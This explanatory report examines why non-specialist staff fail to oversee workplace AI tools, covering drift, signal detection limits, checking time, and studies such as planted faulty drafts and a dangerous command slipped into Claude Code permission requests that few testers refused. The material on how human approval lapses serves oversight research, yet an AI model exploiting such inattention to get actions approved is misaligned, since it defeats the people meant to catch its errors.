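# Why non-specialist staff struggle to oversee AI tools at work, and what adequate oversight would take

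## What does overseeing an AI tool at work involve?

Overseeing an AI tool means watching it in use, detecting its errors, and correcting, overruling or stopping it. Hospitals, welfare offices, banks and employers use software that scores, sorts, drafts or recommends, and they commonly expect the professionals who work with it to catch its mistakes. These professionals know medicine, casework or recruitment, but few are specialists in AI. Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026 that the human overseer is sometimes the last line of defence in managing the risks of AI.

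One working day in a hospital includes most of what overseeing an AI tool involves. A doctor on a general ward starts the morning with a list of patients and each one's estimated risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These figures come from a predictive model, software that finds statistical patterns in past records and uses them to estimate how likely an event is in a new case. The model gives a high score to one patient who looks perfectly well. At midday, a patient's question arrives through the hospital's messaging system with a reply already drafted by a language model, software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce new text on request. The doctor can send, edit or delete the reply. In the afternoon, the doctor learns by email that the supplier of the sepsis model has released a new version and that the hospital will switch to it on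 Monday.

An AI agent pursues a goal through several steps and acts on its own conclusions, instead of only producing a score or a draft. In the same hospital, an agent might send the reply, order a blood test and book the follow-up appointment before the doctor had read anything. Overseeing an agent therefore means supervising a process while it runs rather than approving each output.

The provider is the company that developed and supplies the sepsis model. The deployer is the hospital, which uses the model in its work. The overseer is the person the deployer expects to carry out oversight, in this case a doctor who also has a full-time job treating patients. This double role is normal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that user and overseer are roles, and that one radiologist can fill both. They also define oversight as a deliberate activity that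 an organisation has to assign explicitly and prepare people for. The doctor may never have been given that assignment. The score appeared on the screen, and everyone assumed that a doctor would notice if it was wrong.

### Case review and system monitoring

The score and the draft both require case review, which means checking a single output of a tool before or after someone uses it. For the score, the doctor examines the patient who looks well, reads the laboratory results and decides whether to start treatment. A decision that differs from the tool's recommendation is called an override. Reviewing the draft means checking it against the patient's record.

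When the update notice arrives, staff can't tell from a single patient's case whether the new version works better or worse than the old one on this hospital's patients. Finding out takes system monitoring, which means measuring how a tool performs over many cases and over time.

A doctor at the bedside sees too few scores to tell whether an update has made the tool less accurate. Suppose the old version was wrong about one patient in ten and the new version is wrong about one in five. A doctor who reviews 20 scores a week should expect two errors a week before the update and four after it. But at the old error rate, about 13 per cent of weeks would have four or more errors by chance, and at the new rate, about 21 per cent would have two or fewer. Someone who checks 2,000 scores across the hospital would expect roughly 200 errors before the update and 400 after it, a difference far too large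 to be due to chance.

The doctor may not even learn which scores were wrong, because patients move to other wards and treatment may prevent the illness that the model predicted. Even when the doctor knows the outcome, it can't prove a single risk estimate wrong. If a model gives a patient a 20 per cent risk of sepsis, the patient could fall ill or stay well without contradicting it. The estimate is sound if about a fifth of all the patients who receive it develop sepsis. This property, called calibration, can only be assessed across a group of patients.

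A tool's performance can also slip while the software stays the same, because its data, surroundings or use have changed. This is called drift. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four anonymous clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, all with unchanged models and thresholds. None kept the performance it had shown in testing before deployment. Calibration worsened consistently, often before any detectable fall in the models' ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning than outcomes, which take time to reach the records. The evidence base is narrow, but a clinician looking at a single score would have had little chance of seeing these signals.

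Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of software updates directly in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. They ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial tool that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on the same 117,709 screening examinations from Norway and counted how many examinations in each group received the top score.

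| Group of examinations | Top score, older version | Top score, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Cancers that came to light between screening rounds (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| Recalls that turned up no cancer (3,071) | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The new version is clearly better on the 737 cancers found at screening, but the totals hide changes in both directions. Of those cancers, 58 gained the top score and 11 lost it. Among the cancers that surfaced between rounds, 23 gained it and 24 lost it, so the total barely changed. The new version also gave the top score to more of the false alarms.

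A radiologist reading these images would have come across one of the 11 downgraded cancers about once in every 10,700 examinations, and would have seen only the new score, not the old one. Coming across one would not have helped much either, because the radiologist might reasonably have concluded that the update had made the tool worse. The study ran the software on old images, so it cannot show how radiologists would have responded to either version.

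The provider's figures do not show how well a tool will work at a particular hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research literature, describes a UK regional programme in which the AI would have recalled 48.3 per cent of women at the supplier's preset threshold. After the programme adjusted the threshold using its own data, the recall rate was 13.0 per cent. The rate then roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, not to the AI. Only local evaluation, which means testing a tool on the deployer's own data and cases, reveals such problems.

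The same division of labour exists outside hospitals. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues apply it to platforms that match applicants with jobs. A recruiter can judge whether one candidate suits one post, but would need aggregate data to see whether the platform has been passing over older applicants for a year.

System monitoring cannot replace case review either, because a tool that performs very well on average can still be wrong about the patient in front of the doctor. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that auditing a sample of past cases has two further weaknesses. The harm may already have happened, and errors in cases outside the sample can stay hidden.

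A hospital therefore needs both, usually from different people. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist corrects individual patient reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer monitors the tool for drift, and a clinical lead can suspend its use for some groups of patients. Many real arrangements are much looser. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on radiology AI, notes that monitoring often depends on informal user feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events. Where user feedback is the main channel, the organisation relies on doctors to report a decline in the tool's performance that they are badly placed to notice.

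### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives from this four conditions that an overseer, such as the doctor, must meet. The overseer needs causal power (a real ability to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. These conditions follow because people can reliably avert a harm only if some action open to them would avert it, they know that the harm is coming and which action to take, they are in a state to take it, and they want to.

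**Power to intervene** depends mostly on authority. The doctor can disregard the sepsis score and rewrite the draft, which is enough for a single case, but someone else decides whether to hold back Monday's update or switch the model off for the whole ward. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Formal permission can also be a pseudo-option. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. An override is also of little use if it is available for only a moment.

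**Knowledge** depends on expertise, but also on time and money. An overseer has to understand, well enough for the task, what the tool is doing, where it is likely to fail, how they can intervene and what each intervention would lead to. The ward doctor already has the medical knowledge, but judging the score also takes some idea of which data went into it, and several minutes with the patient. The doctor also needs to know the model's error rate since the update, which the hospital has to pay somebody to measure. Written instructions do not guarantee that an overseer knows enough. Laux gives the example of a new overseer who receives two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad. The employer can then record that it gave instructions, but finding out whether they work would mean testing the overseer afterwards, which is slow and expensive.

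**Self-control**, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, is a person's ability to direct their own attention and actions. Severe lack of sleep can undermine it, and so can work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Employers influence most of these conditions through rosters and workloads, which depend on staffing budgets. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, includes questions on whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift and whether they are free of other tasks while they oversee. A doctor who looks at risk scores between patients has neither a workload limit nor time set aside for oversight.

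**Fitting intentions** means the overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Employers can undermine these intentions even in well-meaning staff. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates to interview; when the ranking is unfair, these duties conflict. A rule that staff must file a report after each override can have a similar effect, because people who doubt they can justify an override may let a bad output stand. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised automated debt notices against welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, is a severe case. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, management targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

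The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and no experiment has established them as a set. Sterz and colleagues say that much more empirical research is needed on how the conditions relate to particular features of a workplace, and they leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. They also hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if that person has the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it. On this view, a hospital that withholds any of the three cannot fairly pass the blame to the doctor.

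### Experts in the work and experts in AI failure

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of people who can oversee an AI system. Domain experts, such as doctors, judges or recruiters, know the work well enough to tell whether an output is right. Oversight experts are trained to detect failures in AI systems. For example, a clinical safety officer who tracks a model's error rate is doing the work of an oversight expert, but may be unable to tell whether a given scan shows a haemorrhage.

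Most workplaces rely on domain experts to oversee AI tools, which makes sense for case review because it requires their knowledge. Recognizing that a tool has misread a brain scan takes radiological training, and judging a credit score takes some knowledge of lending. Using existing staff also saves money. A doctor has to decide on treatment with or without a risk score, so making the doctor the overseer adds no salary, whereas hiring a specialist in AI failure would. European law allows domain experts to fill this role if they have the necessary competence, training and authority.

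However, professionals' habits suit judging one case at a time. Experience in the work also doesn't reliably prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. And domain experts who take on oversight tend to keep working as they did before the tool arrived. Faas and colleagues saw this in four workshops where computer scientists and psychologists had to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant received 82 graded answers and had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The groups were small and the time limit was artificial, so the workshops are weak evidence of how many errors such overseers would miss in practice. Participants felt better about approaches that spread their attention unevenly, such as focusing on borderline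 grades or on the kinds of answer the AI handled badly. To do that, they needed to know where the system was weak, and one of their main requests to the designers was for more insight into what it could do and how it reached its grades.

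## How much time does checking take, and how much do staff have?

Many overseers have little more time in their ordinary jobs than the artificial limit of about 15 seconds per graded answer that Faas and colleagues set. Primary care doctors in the United States typically work through about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day, or 36 seconds a message, according to the 2024 paper *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. Whether a doctor at that pace would notice a faulty AI draft depends on how well they can tell wrong drafts from right ones, and on how suspicious they have to be before they stop and correct one. Signal detection theory treats these as separate factors.

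### Why rare errors are hard to find

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe how well people, such as radar operators, pick out a faint signal from background noise. In case review, the signal is a wrong output. The reviewer either flags an output, by correcting, querying or rejecting it, or lets it pass. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate.

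The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. For correct outputs, suspicion follows a bell curve. For wrong outputs it follows a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher up. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A reviewer who flags 80 per cent of the wrong outputs and 10 per cent of the correct ones therefore has a d' of 2.12. A reviewer who guesses at random has a d' of 0.

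The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer raises an alarm. Reviewers can move it whenever they like, and a lower criterion catches more errors but produces more false alarms. Raising d' is harder because it takes more skill, better information or more attention to each case.

Even a reviewer with good sensitivity will find that most alarms are false if errors are rare. Suppose a tool gets 5 per cent of its outputs wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and a reviewer with H = 0.8 catches 40 of them. The same reviewer, with F = 0.1, also flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are right. The better the tool, the worse this gets:

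| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Each false alarm costs the reviewer time, so there is good reason to raise fewer of them. The theory gives the best place for the criterion. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the reviewer should raise an alarm only when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a correct one:

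(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a missed error)

At a 5 per cent error rate, the first fraction is 19. The reviewer in the table, who catches 80 per cent of errors, is in effect treating a missed error as about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. A busy reviewer may weigh them differently, because a false alarm takes up their own time immediately, while a missed error may surface months later in another office. If the reviewer gives the two equal weight, the best criterion yields a hit rate of only 37 per cent, or 14 per cent at a 1 per cent error rate, even though the reviewer's sensitivity hasn't changed. A competent, attentive reviewer can therefore let most errors through by responding sensibly to how rare they are and how little time there is. Automation bias and pressure to agree with the tool would lower the hit rate further.

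The model is a considerable simplification because it treats all wrong outputs as if they came from one bell curve. In practice, some errors are much easier to see than others. A reviewer can spot a misspelt name by reading the page, but to notice a missing warning they have to think of it unprompted.

### What the minutes add up to

This example uses assumed numbers to show how much time careful checking would take one person. A tool produces 100 outputs a day, of which five are wrong. A reviewer who checks the outputs against the underlying records spends four minutes on each and catches 80 per cent of the errors. A reviewer who skims them spends 30 seconds on each and catches 30 per cent.

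| | Careful check | Skim |
|---|---|---|
| Time per output | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Time per day | 6.7 hours | 50 minutes |
| Errors caught per day | 4 | 1.5 |
| Errors that pass per day | 1 | 3.5 |
| Errors that pass in 220 working days | 220 | 770 |

The careful check takes nearly a whole working day, even before the reviewer acts on any alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, there would be 13 or 14 alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to resolve, they would add two and a quarter hours and push the job past eight hours. The skim fits easily around other work but misses more than three times as many errors.

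How steeply the hit rate falls as people speed up will vary by tool and task, and a deployer can only find out by timing its own staff on cases with known errors. Reviewers cannot easily judge it themselves. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who points out that people generally know when they have finished writing something but have no such sign when they are checking. They don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. A reviewer who has found nothing after 30 seconds cannot tell whether another three minutes would turn something up, and usually has other work waiting.

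### Tests with planted errors

To measure a hit rate, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they plant the errors themselves. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before "sending" it (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, a hit rate of about one in three. Only one doctor corrected all four.

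Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a typo in the name of a medicine, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a draft that attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the last error. For each error, at least 65 per cent of the doctors missed it, and between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty draft unchanged. At least a fifth therefore edited the draft but left the error in. This makes edits poor evidence that anyone has checked a draft, though an organisation looking at its own logs could easily assume that an edited draft had been checked.

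Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use. These percentages are rough because the study had only 20 participants and four errors, and doctors may take more care with real patients than with fictitious ones. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if real drafts are wrong less often, their errors should be harder to find. Because all the doctors did the same task, the study doesn't measure how many more errors they would have caught with more time.

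A much larger test comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it acts. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show that users are careless, because if one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent. An approval rate does not show whether the rejected requests were the dangerous ones, so an organisation that tracks only how often its staff agree with a tool cannot tell whether they are catching its mistakes.

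To get a hit rate, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

This result calls for caution. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "yes". However, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more alert than usual. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, which gave it an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the effect is very large, and it fits what signal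 detection theory would predict for a reviewer who sees one bad request after dozens of harmless ones.

The published figures do not include how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their d' cannot be calculated exactly. If they refused about 3 per cent, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests of all kinds, their d' would have been around 0.8, well below the 2.12 in the earlier example. That would mean the testers were reluctant to raise an alarm and also poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, perhaps because many had stopped reading the requests.

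The same users, however, reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them for whole pieces of work. They may reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But it suggests that people who approve a stream of small requests with little scrutiny will still examine a less frequent, more substantial proposal. How an organisation divides up the checking may matter as much as the total time it allows for it.

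### How long staff take in practice

Field evidence on checking times is more limited, and the most useful recent work comes from social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, looked at tools that record conversations and turn them into transcripts, summaries or draft case notes. Its February 2026 report draws on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026).

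The local authorities expected social workers to check and correct every document but had not decided what checking should involve, so practice varied. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said that some social workers skimmed the text for two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and then pasted it into the official record. Others went line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, adds in *Scribe and prejudice* that some spent hours checking, and says it is unclear how much checking these documents need.

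One social worker found that a tool had recorded a client as having suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the social worker telling the institute that the mistake could have had consequences later if it had gone into the case note. Others had seen wrong names in children's files, and talk about someone's cat. Bruff said that none of the interviewees believed such errors were getting into their own records, but that some had seen them in colleagues' work. Not all of them can be right about their own checking, but they would not know about the errors they had missed.

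The interviews show that staff with the same duty, using the same kind of tool, can differ in checking time by a factor of 30 or more, and that their employers have given them no standard to work to. They do not show how common any of this is, because the sample is small, the checking times are people's own estimates, and nobody compared the finished notes with the recordings.

A case from American health insurance is at the far end of the range. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the insurer Cigna. The software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for that illness, and flags any mismatch. It follows fixed rules and is much simpler than a modern AI model, but the oversight arrangement is the same, in that a computer recommends a refusal and a professional signs it. In many states,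 insurance rules require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 cases took about ten seconds. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

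Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The documents do not show how many of the refusals were wrong, and many may have been justified under the policies. But no one can examine a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is accurate, the doctors must have caught almost none of the system's errors, however skilled they were.

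Surveys of the wider workforce suggest the same, though they are weaker evidence. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 employed US adults by Resume Now, a company that offers an AI résumé builder. In it, 35 per cent said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Some of them may hardly use AI, since only 52 per cent of all respondents said it played any part in their working week. A survey of US adults by the vendor Connext Global (2026) found that only 17 per cent consider workplace AI reliable without human oversight. If both surveys are roughly right, many people skip the check for reasons other than confidence in the tool.

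SurveyMonkey (2026), working with the broadcaster CNBC, reached the more reassuring conclusion in August that workers who use AI feel more productive and "show no signs of overreliance". But a questionnaire cannot settle whether workers rely too much on AI. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation were satisfied with the drafts even though most of them had just sent several faulty ones.

### Where the saved time goes

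Staff can check a tool's work in part of the time it saves them only if it saves more time than a proper check takes and the organisation has not already committed the saved time to something else. Managers often assume that staff will have this time.

The first condition often fails for patient messages. Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts cut clinicians' response times by about 20 seconds, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing the drafts might offset the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although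 many clinicians felt less burdened.

Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. They concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would have needed to write the reply (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). In that case, the tool frees no time for oversight and can save time only if doctors check less.

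This creates a problem for anyone evaluating a tool by the time it saves, because the less carefully staff check its output, the more time it appears to save. For example, a social worker might write four case notes a day at 30 minutes each, or two hours in all. (These numbers are again assumptions.) During a pilot, the tool drafts the notes and the social worker skims each one in five minutes, so the pilot records a saving of 100 minutes a day. A proper check would have taken 15 minutes a note, which would have reduced the saving to an hour. If the manager then fills the 100 minutes with another home visit, the social worker has time only to skim the notes, and has to find another 40 minutes in the evening to check them properly.

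In interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reported in Professional Social Work Magazine, managers spoke of pressure to show that the transcription tools gave a return on investment or saved money. One wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. One social worker recalled that their team usually talked about how much time the tool had saved, not about quality. Bruff said in the CELCIS webinar that councils often bought the tools because they were short of staff and money, so they tended to evaluate them for efficiency savings. Some councils examined the quality of the records in depth, and others wanted to but lacked the resources.

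Parker reports that most of the social workers told the institute they could, so far, decide how to use the time they saved, but one team leader thought that service targets, such as larger caseloads or quicker appointments, could change this. Parker wants employers to protect the saved time for reviewing, and wants any cost-benefit calculation to include the time that safe use takes.

Even an employer who agrees may find that staff have no spare time. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the same webinar that the council's children and families staff worked on average nine hours a week more than it paid them for. The council had considered hiring administrative staff but had no budget for them. In a pilot in its adult protection team, a transcription tool saved up to nine hours a week on average. If the children's staff saved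 as much, they would only be back to their contracted hours and would still have no time for checking. Morgan said the council did not introduce the tool to cut costs, but that some other areas had used the freed time to give social workers more cases. Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every note and first-line managers to do a further quality check, which adds to the managers' work as well.

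Cigna's savings depended on doctors not spending time on each claim. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim in the usual way, after review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. PXDX removed most of that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A conventional review of each refusal would probably have cost more than that. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that requiring doctors to review every refusal individually would mean hiring many more of them. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 60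 doctors.

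## What does an overseer need to know, and how quickly does it go out of date?

Extra time helps a reviewer only if they know what to look for. Professionals already know their own work, and that knowledge changes slowly. They also need to know how their type of AI tends to fail and how their particular tool behaves in their workplace. What they know about the tool can go out of date overnight, sometimes without anyone telling them it has changed.

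### Three errors in one letter

Suppose a language model drafts a discharge letter for a patient going home after a chest infection, and the draft contains three errors.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin, which thins the blood. Catching this error takes knowledge of the work. A doctor knows that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. An AI specialist with no medical training would see nothing wrong, and knowing how the hospital had set up the tool would not help.

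The draft also describes the patient as a lifelong non-smoker, but the record doesn't mention smoking. Medical training gives the doctor no reason to doubt the sentence. Someone who knows how language models fail, and in particular that they tend to fill gaps with plausible statements, would look for the claim's source and find none.

Finally, the draft lists the patient's latest kidney test as normal and links to a real result. But this hospital's tool receives laboratory results only once a night, and a test this morning was abnormal. The sentence makes medical sense and has a real source, so a reader would look for a newer result only if they knew about the overnight transfer.

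Knowing about the transfer is an example of local knowledge, meaning knowledge of a particular tool in a particular workplace. Local knowledge also includes the data the provider trained the tool on, its error rates for different groups of people, its settings and its current version. Recruiters need it as much as doctors do. If an employer has set its screening software to drop applicants with a career gap of more than a year, nobody can tell that from reading the shortlist.

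Experience with one type of AI may not prepare staff to oversee another. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, point out that a predictive model can do well on the patients its developers tested and then lose accuracy in a new population or institution. A language model can produce fluent text that leaves out a critical alternative, builds on a false premise or sounds more certain than it should. A doctor who has learned to distrust risk scores for unusual patients may not think to check a well-written letter for omissions.

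Sometimes the local knowledge an overseer needs does not exist. Various US medical centres use a commercial score that predicts death. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* describes a test of the score on 1,399 outpatients with metastatic cancer, and says the researchers knew of no previous independent validation. Without such a test, even a well-informed doctor can't know how often the score is wrong for these patients.

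### What professionals say they know

The survey in *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care* (Vimalananda, Kragen and Leibowitz, 2026) gives some idea of how ready American primary care clinicians feel to evaluate AI. In October 2025, the researchers contacted 989 randomly chosen clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration, the largest integrated health system in the United States, and 170 (17.2 per cent) replied. About three in five respondents were doctors, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

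Two thirds of the respondents already used AI at work, but only 36.5 per cent felt confident describing where bias in an AI application might come from, and 47.6 per cent thought they had a good grasp of the ethical issues. Only 26.5 per cent had received any AI training, formal or informal, and for some this training came from YouTube. Most seemed aware of the gap in their knowledge. More than two thirds were moderately or very apprehensive about the accuracy of AI output. When asked for their top three training priorities, 58.8 per cent included learning to evaluate output, and 78.2 per cent included learning to fit AI into their workflow.

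These figures measure confidence rather than ability. More than 80 per cent of respondents described themselves as early adopters of new technology, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. If so, the clinicians who did not reply may know less.

The survey's knowledge questions covered bias, ethics and the definition of AI, but not the error rate, settings or version of any tool the clinicians were using, so the survey provides very little evidence about local knowledge. It also covers only one health system and can't be used as evidence about caseworkers, recruiters or insurance staff.

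### How a tool drifts

Local knowledge can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Before each cancer outpatient's appointment at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, a model uses the past six months of the patient's records to estimate their risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is 10 per cent or higher, the software prompts the oncologist to talk with the patient about their wishes for treatment and the end of life.

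When the pandemic began in 2020, many appointments moved to telephone or video, and more patients had no recent blood tests. The model had been trained on pre-pandemic records, in which patients without recent tests were presumably more likely to be well. Now some patients had no tests because they were staying at home. The missing results probably lowered their scores. Fewer scores reached the 10 per cent threshold, so prompts did not appear for some patients who needed the conversation.

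Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, traced these changes across 237,336 appointments:

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments by telephone or video | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Appointments with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
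| Appointments that the model flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Patients who died within 180 days and whom the model had flagged | 58.8% | 42.3% |

In the later period, appointments with no preceding tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for those with tests. Some of that gap must reflect real differences in health. But the patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate had hardly changed since before the pandemic, so better health alone is unlikely to explain why the model flagged fewer patients. The study covers one institution and could not measure everything that affects how sick a patient is.

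According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a routine technical check revealed that the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The nearest figure in Parikh and colleagues' preprint is a 6.8-point fall in the share of appointments flagged. The share of deaths that the model had flagged in advance fell by 16.5 points, or by about 12 points when the researchers picked a random appointment for each patient instead of the first. Parikh told KFF Health News, which produced the article, that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed.

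An oncologist with 20 appointments a week would have gone from seeing about seven prompts a week to between five and six. That drop is too small to notice, and when a prompt is missing, there is nothing on the screen to question.

Even a monitoring team could have missed the decline by tracking the wrong metric. The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that the model's overall discrimination, its ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones, did not markedly decline. If every score drops by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same but fewer patients cross a fixed threshold. Calibration also held up fairly well, unlike in the systems that Kopanitsa followed.

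A different mechanism affected a score that the Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million patients to estimate their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that 18.3 per cent of the patients rated as high-risk in 2016 went into hospital or died within that time, but only 14.3 per cent in 2020. That meant about 18,300 more false alarms. In both years, the algorithm caught roughly 48 per cent of the patients who went into hospital or died. However, the threshold they studied always flags the tenth of patients with the highest scores. Hospital stays and deaths became rarer during the pandemic, so more of that tenth were false alarms.

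During the pandemic, a sepsis model at the University of Michigan issued so many more alerts that it threatened to overwhelm doctors. The health system stopped using the model, but staff discovered the overload only months into the pandemic, according to Slate's *How the Pandemic Made Algorithms Go Haywire*. Deployers can also cause drift themselves. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites a case in which predictions of death suddenly became less accurate at the same time as the electronic records system changed.

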